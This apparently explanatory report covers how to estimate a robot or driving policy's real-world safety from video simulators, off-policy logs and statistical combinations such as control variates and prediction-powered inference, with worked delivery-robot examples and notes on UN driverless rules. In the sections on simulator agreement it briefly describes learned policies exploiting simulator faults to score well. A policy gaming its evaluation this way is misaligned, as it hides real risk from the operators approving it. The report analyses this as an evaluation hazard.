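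*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator called HF-WM and compares its results with real ones for six policies from the same leaderboard. Each policy was compared on the same 90 real sessions, for a total of 540 comparisons, and GPT-5 judged from the generated video whether each run succeeded. The simulated and real success rates had a linear correlation of 0.983 and a rank correlation of 0.956. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was only 0.002, due to a predicted tie between two policies whose real successes differed by one session in 90.

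HF-WM's simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage points. This difference is small, and it is the most relevant figure for anyone who has to approve a policy. The simulator may still have been wrong about more than 2.4% of sessions, because wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures can cancel out in the overall rate.

A more serious limitation is that the policy never had to react to a generated image, because HF-WM received the first image of each session and the sequence of actions the policy had already taken. The test shows that the simulator can predict the outcome of known actions. A candidate policy that has never run on a real robot has no recorded actions, so it would have to choose them from the simulator's generated images. Small errors in those images could then change what it does next.

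Thousands of simulated runs make each policy's score more precise, but the correlations are calculated from only eight policies in one study and six in the other. If we treat the policies as random draws from a larger population, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to almost 1 for RoboWorld, and from about 0.85 to almost 1 for HF-WM. The agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but leaderboards tend to include both weak and strong policies, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

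### Who decides whether a run succeeded

Someone or something also has to judge whether the robot succeeded in simulation, and the choice of judge can change the result. When Jeon and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the linear correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.944. When they kept GPT-4o but counted only full successes, it fell to 0.901. Letting the judge use images from the robot's wrist camera, which contain the most glitches, lowered the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.862.

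The scale from 0 to 5 does better than a simple count of successes partly because it gives credit to runs in which the simulator breaks down. If an object vanishes from the video just as the gripper touches it, the run can still earn 3 points because the policy was doing well until then. This is a sensible way to rank policies but a poor way to estimate how often a policy fails, because nobody knows how such a run would have ended. A safety assessment would have to count those runs as unknown or as failures.

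Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, trained a language model to judge simulated runs and compared its scores with those of human judges on more than 5,000 videos. Both used a scale from 0 to 3. A run gets 2 or 3 if it has the same outcome as the real run and 0 or 1 if it doesn't, and video quality determines which of the two scores it gets. The model gave exactly the same score as the human judges for 87.8% of the videos and was at most one point off for 99.2%. The second figure can include videos where the model and the human judges disagreed about whether the simulation predicted the right outcome, because scores of 1 and 2 are only one point apart.

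### What a simulator needs to get right

Ma and colleagues also studied which properties make a video model good for evaluating policies. They joined 324,000 short simulated segments from entries to a public competition into complete runs and had people score the runs on the same scale. They then examined which automatic measures of video quality correlated with high scores.

Some popular measures correlated negatively with the human scores. Background steadiness, for example, had a correlation of −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background but does not reflect the robot's actions. The best single measure was whether objects keep their appearance from frame to frame, corrected so that motionless videos could not score well. Its correlation was 0.88, partly because the human scores themselves include video quality.

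A simulator also has to follow the robot's commands over long periods. In one experiment, supplying the commands as images aligned with the camera view raised the score for matching the arm's true path from 0.16 to 0.35. Feeding them through a separate channel of the network, a common alternative, hardly helped.

General-purpose video models often began plausibly and then drifted, so that objects changed identity or the viewpoint shifted. A memory of the first image and of earlier frames reduced this drift. In the last eight seconds of a 40-second run, it cut a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video from 321 to 98. An eight-second test like Google DeepMind's would be too short to show most of this drift.

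When Ma and colleagues ran policies in several simulators on four tasks, the models from the competition often overestimated success. Their videos looked convincing even when the robot's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1, the simulator that the researchers built, came closer to the real success rates, but they still list optimism about failures that involve contact as a problem to solve. Google DeepMind's simulator had underestimated success, so an operator cannot assume that a video simulator errs in either direction without checking it.

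### Whether agreement carries over to a new policy

A simulator that accurately predicted the results of earlier policies may be wrong about a new one. The new policy may reach situations that the earlier ones never reached, or it may have learned to exploit the simulator's faults, as happened with the robotic fish whose simulated motor could do things the real motor could not.

Suppose the operator in the earlier example adds a fifth policy. It fails on 20% of real trips but only 1% of simulated trips, because it relies on a manoeuvre that Simulator X models incorrectly. The worst policy now ranks first in simulation. The linear correlation drops from 1.00 to 0.11 and the rank correlation from 1.00 to 0, and the operator could not have foreseen this from the results for the first four policies.

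Some measurements support this worry. Tu and colleagues compared video simulators on 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs. All six existing models followed the robot's actions less accurately on the failed runs, and the error of OSCAR, one of the best, was 60% higher. Tu and colleagues think the models tend to generate futures that look like success because they learned mostly from successful demonstrations. The successful and failed runs came from different collections, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a simulator that predicts failures less accurately than successes is a particular problem for safety testing.

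HF-WM addresses this with extra training on altered versions of the actions in successful recordings, for example with the gripper opening too early. The training rewards the model for videos that follow the altered actions and look physically possible. Before this training, a cup in the model's videos could hang in the air after the gripper released it. Afterwards, the model's error was almost the same on failed and successful runs.

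However, Google DeepMind's simulator worked fairly well with new objects and backgrounds. RoboWorld ranked policies correctly in scenes from outside its training data, and it also reproduced one policy's tendency to pick up the wrong object.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which ranks policies in ordinary surroundings. This shows that the simulated ranking hardly changes with the scenery, but not whether the real ranking would change in a place such as a mine.

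None of these three groups tested a policy in the same simulator it had trained in. The policies that As and colleagues trained in a conventional simulator with plain randomisation met their cost limit only in that simulator. The high correlations are therefore a good reason to use video simulators to compare policies that learned from real demonstrations, but a much weaker reason to trust a simulator's score for a policy that has trained for millions of steps to score well in it. Developers can reduce the risk by testing the candidate in a second simulator with different faults, and by including some simulator-trained policies when they compare simulated scores with real ones.

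### What vehicle regulators ask for

Comparing scores in this way is harder for cars than for robot arms. The robots in these studies failed often enough for researchers to measure a failure rate in 90 sessions, but serious car accidents are so rare that a real test may contain none. A carmaker that wants to use simulation as evidence of safety therefore has to show in other ways that the simulator is accurate, and international rules now cover this.

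On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring their cars on the road. They must also ensure that their test environments, including virtual testing tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

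Simulation is one of three kinds of testing in the draft rules, along with track and real-world tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes the draft as relying on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics. That leaves much to the manufacturer's argument and its assessor.

A proposed amendment from June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that produces the simulated results) and identify its limitations, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. This requirement is sensible given the objection above, because a simulator that is accurate for motorway driving in dry weather may be inaccurate for a snowy side street. An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex,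 already has an annex of principles for assessing whether a virtual toolchain is credible.

The new rules need more than the forum's vote to take effect. They come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect in late January 2027. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement, and countries apply it through their own national rules. Both texts may soon change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

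## Estimating a candidate's results from another policy's records

Off-policy evaluation uses the baseline's logs to estimate how a candidate would do in the real environment. It doesn't need a simulator, so simulator errors can't affect the estimate. But the logs contain few trips like the ones the candidate would make, and may contain none if the trips are long.

### Reweighting logged trips

Importance sampling uses samples from one distribution to estimate properties of another. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) develops several versions of it for agents that make a series of decisions. The method gives more weight to logged trips that the candidate would have been more likely than the baseline to make.

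If $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of trajectory $\tau$, the candidate's expected cost is

$$J_C(\pi) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,C(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_{\text{base}}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{base}}(\tau)}\,C(\tau).$$

The right-hand side is an average over trips that the baseline makes, and the operator has records of those. In the fraction, the probability of the starting situation and the world's responses to each action appear both above and below the line, so they cancel. That leaves the importance weight:

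$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The operator multiplies each logged trip's cost by its weight and averages the results. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many possible logs, and it doesn't require a model of how the world responds.

The baseline delivery robot goes fast on 20% of steps and candidate A on 50%, so a fast step has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a slow step 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A ten-step trip with two fast steps, which is typical for the baseline, has a weight of about 0.15. A ten-step trip with five, which is typical for A, has a weight of about 9.3.

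Precup and colleagues also derived per-decision importance sampling, which weights each near miss by the choices up to that point and ignores the rest of the trip:

$$\hat J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k^{(i)}\Big)\,c_t^{(i)}.$$

The robot's actions after a near miss can't have caused it, so the factors for those later steps add only noise and can be dropped. A near miss on the first step then counts as 2.5, whatever happens on the other nine steps. The estimate is still unbiased and usually varies less.

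### Why long trips are a problem

Under the baseline, the average weight of a step is 1, but the average squared weight is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.5625. These factors multiply over a trip, so the average squared weight is about 87 after ten steps and about 7,500 after twenty.

A common way to express the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trips that would carry about as much information as the log:

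$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

For twenty-step trips, 7,500 logged trips are therefore worth roughly one trip by A.

Trips with six or more fast steps account for half of A's near misses, but just over half of logs of 100 ten-step trips contain no such trip. The whole-trip estimate is right on average because a few logs give estimates that are far too high, while most give estimates that are too low. In roughly six out of ten logs of this size, the estimate would be within A's limit of 0.05, although the true value is 0.10.

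Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of horizon, and an operator can easily miss it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the exact variance of the weights in a small model of a home-visiting programme. The variance rises from 2.8 for runs of four steps to 256 for sixteen and 5.8 billion for sixty-four. The survey also estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated runs, and its estimate was lower for sixty-four steps than for thirty-two. The runs with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample, so the estimate was much too low.

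### Capping and normalising the weights

A simple remedy is to cap the weights, which limits how much any one trip can affect the estimate but also leaves out part of the candidate's harm. If the operator caps each trip's weight at 5, the average estimate for A falls from 0.10 to about 0.043, which is under the limit. Capping is cautious when estimating a non-negative reward, because it can only make the candidate look worse, but when estimating harm it makes the candidate look safer.

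*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses capped weights to estimate from patients' records how treatment policies would have done, then repeats the calculation without the cap. This check is useful because a large difference between the two results would show that the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of cap.

Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips. A huge weight then appears in the denominator too, so the estimate can't exceed the largest cost in the log. Precup and colleagues note that this weighted version is biased but often more stable.

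Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that with a single logged trip the normalised weight is always 1, so on average the estimate equals the baseline's performance. As the log grows, the estimate moves towards the candidate's performance. Because of this bias, the estimate for A would start at 0.04 and move towards 0.10, so an operator with too little data would tend to conclude that A is about as safe as the policy it is replacing.

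### Weighting situations instead of whole trips

Marginalised importance sampling avoids the long product. It asks how much more often the candidate would be in a given situation at step $t$, without asking how it got there:

$$\hat J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\hat d_t^{\,\pi}(s_t^{(i)})}{\hat d_t^{\,\text{base}}(s_t^{(i)})}\;\rho_t^{(i)}\,c_t^{(i)}.$$

Here $\hat d_t^{\,\pi}(s)$ is the estimated chance that the candidate is in situation $s$ at step $t$, and $\hat d_t^{\,\text{base}}(s)$ is the baseline's. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) estimates the candidate's chances one step at a time. It starts from the logged starting situations and repeatedly uses single-step weights to estimate where the candidate would go next. The paper proves that, given enough data, the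 mean squared error grows at most with the cube of the number of steps.

In the delivery example the situation never changes, so the first fraction is 1 and no weight exceeds 2.5, however long the trip is.

Using marginalised weights requires assuming that the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose instead that a fast step causes a near miss with probability 0.1, but only if the previous step was also fast, and that the recorded situation doesn't include the previous speed. Marginalised weights would multiply each near miss by 2.5 and estimate A's cost at 0.09, while its true cost would be 0.225. Per-decision weights would give the correct cost on average, because they also include the factor of 2.5 for the previous step.

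When situations are complex, such as camera images, a neural network has to learn the ratio between the two policies' chances of reaching each one. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2021) found that earlier methods for this scaled poorly to difficult tasks, sometimes with errors many orders of magnitude too large. The paper's own method did much better, but the paper also proved that its estimates are the same as those of a method that predicts future rewards directly, so the weights add no accuracy.

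### Fitting the candidate's future costs

Fitted value estimation, often called fitted Q-evaluation, predicts costs directly and uses no weights. It learns a function $\hat Q_t(s,a)$, the expected cost from step $t$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows the candidate. A version for trips of fixed length works backwards:

1. For the last step, fit $\hat Q_H$ to the logged costs.
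2. For the step before, add each logged cost to the cost that $\hat Q_H$ predicts for the next situation, averaged over the actions the candidate might take there. Fit $\hat Q_{H-1}$ to these totals.
3. Repeat until the first step, then average the predictions over the logged starting situations and the candidate's first actions.

The method needs only the baseline's logs and the candidate's action probabilities. For the delivery robot, it is equivalent to the earlier shortcut of multiplying near misses per fast step by five.

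The estimate varies little from log to log, but it can be wrong by an unknown amount. If the baseline always slows down at blind corners, the log contains no fast steps there. The fitted function still returns a number for a fast step at a corner, perhaps the 0.02 it learned from straight corridors. Jiang and Li (2015) object in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of bias is hard to measure from the data, which makes the estimates less credible.

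### Correcting a fitted model with real outcomes

Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted model and uses weighted real outcomes to correct it. Working backwards from zero at the end of the trip, it computes

$$\hat J_t = \hat V_t(s_t) + \rho_t\Big(c_t + \hat J_{t+1} - \hat Q_t(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $\hat V_t(s_t)$ is the model's predicted cost averaged over the candidate's actions. The bracket contains the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. The operator averages $\hat J_1$ over the logged trips.

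On a single step of the delivery robot's trip, A's true cost is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Suppose the fitted model wrongly gives fast steps a near-miss probability of 0.01, so it predicts a cost of 0.005 for A. On the 20% of logged steps that are fast, real near misses exceed the prediction by 0.01 on average. With a weight of 2.5, this difference adds 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to the predicted cost, which gives the correct total. If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the differences average zero, so the total is still correct. If both are wrong, the total may be wrong.

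A good model also reduces the variance, but only the part that comes from the baseline's random choice of actions. The long product of weights still multiplies the randomness in how the world responds. Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can avoid this remaining variance without further assumptions, such as that the records describe each situation completely.

This limits the method's value for rare accidents. Jiang and Li tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and it was clearly more accurate than importance sampling. But the car's actions completely determine its movements, so a good model can predict them. Whether the delivery robot has a near miss on a fast step is mostly chance, so even a perfect model couldn't reliably predict it.

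Thomas and Brunskill reduced the variance further by normalising the weights. Their MAGIC estimator also combines weighted real outcomes for the early part of each run with a model for the rest, using the mixture with the smallest estimated squared error. In their simulations, its error was often orders of magnitude below that of earlier methods, though with some bias. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) instead combines a fitted value function with marginalised weights, which keeps the correction without multiplying weights over many steps.

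### How the estimators compare

The delivery example is simple enough that we can calculate how many logged trips each method needs to estimate A's cost with a standard error of 0.02.

| Method | Ten-step trips | Twenty-step trips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trip importance sampling | 40,000 | 7.8 million |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 9,800 | 870,000 |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect model | 9,300 | 820,000 |
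| Marginalised weights | 620 | 1,250 |
| Fitted value estimation | 610 | 1,230 |
| Running A itself | 250 | 500 |

Whole-trip weighting needs 160 times as many ten-step trips as running A. This is worse than the effective sample size suggests because near misses happen only on fast steps, and trips with many fast steps have the largest weights. The last two estimators do well because the example satisfies their assumptions exactly.

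The survey's benchmark produced a similar ranking. Seven estimators scored the same logs from the home-visiting model, which has five situations and two actions. With 500 logged runs of 64 steps, the typical errors relative to the true value were:

| Estimator | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.026 |
| Marginalised weights | 0.134 |
| Doubly robust, normalised | 0.209 |
| Per-decision, normalised | 0.286 |
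| Doubly robust | 1.242 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.055 |
| Whole-trip importance sampling | 2.847 |

An error above 1 is larger than the quantity being estimated. The fitted model had an advantage because, with only five situations, it could represent the true dynamics. When the survey used a wrong model instead, the typical error on 16-step runs rose from 0.21 to 0.41. The doubly robust estimator with a wrong model had no detectable bias, but its typical error was 0.78. With enough data it would become the more accurate of the two, because variance shrinks as the log grows and bias from a wrong model doesn't.

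The ranking of estimators is much less consistent on harder tasks. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) compared estimators on five simulated control tasks, three of them involving walking or hopping robots with runs of 768 steps. No older method had the lowest error on all five. The doubly robust estimator beat the other older methods on two tasks, but on HalfCheetah, a running robot, its ranking of ten policies had a correlation of −0.48 with the true ranking. If that pattern held at the top of the list, choosing the policy it rated best would have been worse, on average, than choosing at random.

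Goli and colleagues' method trains a generative model on short pieces of logged runs, steers it towards actions the candidate policy would take, and joins the pieces into full runs. It did better than the other methods they tested on 11 of 15 combinations of task and measure, but every method's error grew with the length of the run.

Different estimators can also rank policies differently on the same log. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) compared four policies for a medical insurance task. One policy scored highest under normalised importance sampling, and another scored highest under fitted value estimation. When the rankings conflict, an operator has no simple way to tell which estimator is wrong.

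### When logged trips are accurate enough

Off-policy trajectories, which Amodei and colleagues described as reliably accurate, record real consequences, but an estimate for a different policy is accurate only if several further conditions hold. The table shows what happens to the whole-trip estimate for A, averaged over many logs, when one of these conditions fails.

| What is wrong | Estimated cost | True cost |
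|---|---|---|
| The baseline never goes fast in a loading bay | 0.045 | 0.19 |
| The operator thinks the baseline goes fast on 25% of steps | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| Attendants slow the robot in crowds, and the log omits this | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The sensor misses half of all near misses | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The building gets busier after the logging ends | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Coverage means that every action the candidate might take has some chance of appearing in the log. In the first row, one of the ten steps crosses a loading bay where the baseline always goes slowly. A goes fast there half the time, and each fast crossing has a 20% chance of a near miss. The log contains no fast crossings, so reweighting it cannot account for these near misses. The average weight falls to 0.5 instead of 1, which is a useful warning, but normalising the weights removes that warning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*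 (2026) points out that evaluation needs coverage only along the candidate's own trajectories, so the log can omit actions that neither policy would take.

The operator must know how likely the baseline was to take each logged action. In the second row, an error of five percentage points is enough to make A pass, because the error repeats at all ten steps. The survey's test of per-decision weighting with wrong probabilities, on runs of 16 steps, had an average error of 79, although no run could earn a total reward above 16. Developers can avoid such errors by having the agent record its probabilities as it acts. When people made the decisions, analysts have to estimate the probabilities, as in the sepsis study, which used doctors' recorded treatments. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that estimating them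 adds bias.

**No unrecorded cause.** Nothing outside the log may influence both the action and its outcome. In the third row, attendants make the robot move slowly whenever a corridor is crowded, which happens on one step in five. All the logged fast steps were therefore in clear corridors, where the risk of a near miss is 2%. A will run without attendants, and a fast step in a crowd carries a 10% risk. An automated policy that chooses actions using only recorded observations avoids this problem, but human overrides reintroduce it. Medical records are especially prone to it, since a doctor may treat a patient more aggressively because of something not recorded in the chart.

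The log must record the action the robot actually took and the harm that followed. The worst cases are often missing because of faults, for instance when a collision destroys the recorder. A log may also store a command to go fast instead of the emergency braking that overrode it.

The estimate assumes that the real environment will respond to the candidate's actions as it did to the same actions during logging. In the last row, more people use the building and the risk of a fast step doubles. The candidate can cause such a change itself if people behave differently around a faster robot.

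More data doesn't fix any of these faults and only makes the operator more confident in a wrong estimate. A log that developers used to train the candidate can also overstate its performance, as a training simulator can, so Jiang and Li require separate data for the evaluation.

A randomised trial can satisfy several of the conditions by design. The survey describes a 2021 analysis of HeartSteps, a trial in which a phone app sent inactive adults suggestions to move. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 if the person was available, so the analysts knew the action probabilities and no hidden cause could affect the choice. They used the records of 37 people to compare sending suggestions only at home or work with sending none. The best estimate was about 55 more steps in the half hour after each decision, but the 95% interval included zero, so there were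 too few records to establish a benefit.

### Policies that always choose the same action

Many trained policies are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given situation. If the candidate is deterministic, every logged step whose action differs from the candidate's choice has a weight of zero, and one such step makes the weight of the whole trip zero.

Suppose candidate B always goes fast on the first five steps and slowly on the last five. About one baseline trip in 9,500 matches this exactly, and a matching trip has a weight of about 9,500. In a log of 1,000 trips, there is a 90% chance that none matches. Whole-trip importance sampling then estimates B's cost as exactly zero, although its true cost is 0.10. The normalised version divides zero by zero and gives no answer, which is less likely to be mistaken for a good result. In the survey's example of a deterministic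 policy for replacing engines, this happened in 21 of 40 logs with runs of ten steps.

When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, a deterministic candidate's action almost never exactly matches the logged one. Analysts can include similar actions at reduced weight, but this adds bias. Fitted value estimation and learned marginalised weights can both handle a deterministic candidate if the log covers its actions.

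A deterministic baseline is a more serious problem because its log contains only one action for each situation. The effect of a different action there can be estimated only by extrapolating from other situations. The operator can add some randomness to the baseline, but then the real robot will sometimes take actions that its accepted policy would have avoided.

### Ranking grasping policies trained in simulation

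In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues at Google (2019) developed a method for evaluating deterministic policies without importance weights or a model of the world. They applied it to a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin using camera images. Each policy used a learned function to score possible actions and took the one with the highest score.

Every action in a successful grasp must have left success possible, but the log of a failed grasp doesn't show which action caused the failure. Irpan and colleagues therefore proposed SoftOPC, which is the average score a policy gives to logged actions in successful grasps, minus its average for all logged actions. A larger difference suggests that the policy is better at telling actions that leave success possible from those that don't.

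The researchers tested SoftOPC on 15 policies, seven of which had trained only in simulation. The log contained 4,000 real attempts, 40% of them successful. On the real robot, the policies' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. SoftOPC scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with these rates, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variation. The error that such policies minimise in training, a common alternative measure, had a rank correlation of 0.48 and explained 17% of the variation.

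This was a strong result for images and simulation-trained policies, both difficult for importance sampling. But the method assumes that the task either succeeds or fails and that actions have predictable results. When Irpan and colleagues added randomness to a toy task, the rank correlation fell from 0.51 to between 0.18 and 0.39. SoftOPC also only ranks policies, so it can't show whether a policy meets a safety limit.

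Another measure in the study, based on how much better or worse each logged action was than the policy's own choice, explained 74% of the variation in simulated grasping but only 12% on the real robot. An evaluation method that works well in simulation can therefore work poorly on real hardware.

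## Combining simulated and real results in one estimate

Simulated runs of a candidate policy are plentiful but biased, while estimates from the baseline's logs can be unbiased but very noisy. Most methods that combine the two take the simulator's answer and add a correction for its error, which they measure on real data:

$$J_C(\pi) = \tilde J_C(\pi) + \big[J_C(\pi) - \tilde J_C(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\tilde J_C(\pi)$ is the candidate's simulated cost, which the operator can estimate as precisely as they like by running more simulations. The term in brackets is harder to estimate because it is the simulator's error on a policy that may never have run in the real environment.

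### Correcting the estimate for candidate A

The simplest correction assumes that the simulator's error is the same for the candidate as for the baseline. The delivery robot's baseline causes 0.04 near misses per trip in reality and 0.01 in the simulator, so the simulated rate is 0.03 too low. Adding 0.03 to candidate A's simulated rate of 0.025 gives an estimate of 0.055 near misses per trip.

That is just over the limit of 0.05, so the operator would correctly reject A, but only by luck. A milder candidate that goes fast on 35% of steps has a simulated cost of 0.0175. The same correction raises this to 0.0475, so the candidate would pass even though its true cost is 0.07.

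The correction falls short because the simulator's error depends on what the robot does. Each fast step adds 0.015 to the error, and the baseline takes two fast steps per trip where A takes five. The operator therefore corrected for two fast steps when A needs a correction for five.

Importance weights fix this. A is 2.5 times as likely as the baseline to go fast, so each error on a logged fast step should count 2.5 times. The correction becomes 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.075, and the total is 0.025 + 0.075 = 0.10, which is A's true cost. In general form, with $\tilde c(s,a)$ as the simulator's average cost for a given situation and action, the estimate is

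$$\hat J_C(\pi) = \tilde J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\rho_t^{(i)}\Big(c_t^{(i)} - \tilde c\big(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)}\big)\Big).$$

Single-step weights are enough here because the robot's situation never changes. If it did, the operator would also have to reweight the situations and correct the simulator's errors about what happens next, as the doubly robust estimator corrects the errors of a fitted model.

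The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is no less noisy than an estimate from the logs alone. To get a standard error of 0.02, the operator still needs about 620 logged trips, the same as with marginalised weights and no simulator. The simulator predicts the same small risk for every fast step, so it cannot predict which ones will end in a near miss.

### When a simulator reduces the noise

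A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the one we want to estimate and whose average we already know. Suppose an operator has $n$ real runs of a policy and has also simulated each of those scenarios. Run $i$ has real cost $F_i$ and simulated cost $G_i$. The operator has simulated so many other scenarios that the average simulated cost, $\mu_G$, is effectively known. The estimate is

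$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F_i - \beta\,(G_i - \mu_G)\big].$$

If the real runs happened to fall on unusually hard scenarios, their simulated costs will tend to be above $\mu_G$ too, and the estimate subtracts part of the excess. Since $G_i - \mu_G$ averages zero, the result is unbiased for any fixed $\beta$, even if the simulator is badly biased. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\big(\sigma_F^2 - 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(F,G) + \beta^2\sigma_G^2\big).$$

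This is smallest when $\beta = \operatorname{Cov}(F,G)/\sigma_G^2$. Substituting that value gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated costs. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%.

This correlation is across scenarios for a single policy, whereas the high correlations reported for video simulators are across policies, using each policy's average score. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still be unable to predict which scenarios a given policy will fail.

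Like the doubly robust estimator, a control variate cannot remove the noise from chance in how the real world responds. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* proves this limit for its own version of control variates. The method therefore helps little with rare accidents. Suppose the operator could run A in the real building and simulate each trip many times with the same choices of speed. Even a perfect simulator's results would have a correlation of only about 0.10 with the real number of near misses, so using them would remove only 1% of the variance.

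The method works much better when most of the danger is in recognisable scenarios. If nine trips in ten carried a 2% risk of a near miss and the tenth, through a crowded lobby, carried an 80% risk, the predictions of a simulator that could tell the two kinds of trip apart would have a correlation of about 0.79 with real outcomes. That would remove about 62% of the variance.

### Prediction-powered inference

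Statisticians face the same problem whenever they have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for it, and note that their estimate of an average is close to one long used in survey sampling. If $f(X)$ is the predicted outcome for scenario $X$ and $Y$ is the true outcome, the estimate is

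$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

The first average covers $N$ scenarios that have only predictions. The second, which corrects the first, covers $n$ scenarios with both a prediction and a real outcome. This is the control variate with $\beta$ fixed at 1. A 95% confidence interval for large samples is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

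Poor predictions widen the interval but do not invalidate it, provided that both sets of scenarios are independent samples from the same population and the predictor was not trained on the measured scenarios.

For example, suppose a policy fails on 20 of 100 real runs. In simulations of the same 100 scenarios it fails 12 times, and in 11 of those it also failed in the real run. In another 10,000 simulated scenarios it fails 11% of the time. The estimated real failure rate is 11% + (20% − 12%) = 19%, with a margin of error of 6.0 percentage points. The 100 real runs alone give a margin of 7.8 points, and matching the combined estimate's margin would take about 170 real runs.

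Now suppose only two of the 12 simulated failures match real ones, about as many as would match by chance. The estimate is still 19%, but the margin grows to 10.3 points, which is wider than the operator would get from the real results alone.

In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) use the data to choose how much weight to give the simulator's predictions, as in the method of control variates. A useless simulator then gets a weight near zero. They describe the resulting confidence intervals as always improving on those from real data alone.

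That promise holds for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the exact error for small ones, where the estimated weight is noisy. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of real runs, or about 0.24 for 20 runs. A good simulator should easily reach that, but an operator with 20 runs also can't measure the correlation very precisely.

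### Methods that need real runs of the candidate

Several groups have used control variates and prediction-powered inference to make robot and vehicle tests cheaper. Both methods require real outcomes for the policy being evaluated, so they cannot be used to evaluate a policy that has never run in the real environment.

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to driving. They rebuilt each scene from one driving policy's real drives in a simulator that uses a neural network to reconstruct recorded surroundings. For 138 drives through intersections, they had the car's closest distance to another vehicle both in reality and in simulation. They also had simulated distances for another 781 scenes.

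The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 real drives. With only 781 extra scenes, the average simulated distance was itself an estimate, so even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by no more than 85%. For the other three combinations of road type and measure, the reduction was between 69.5% and 81.7%.

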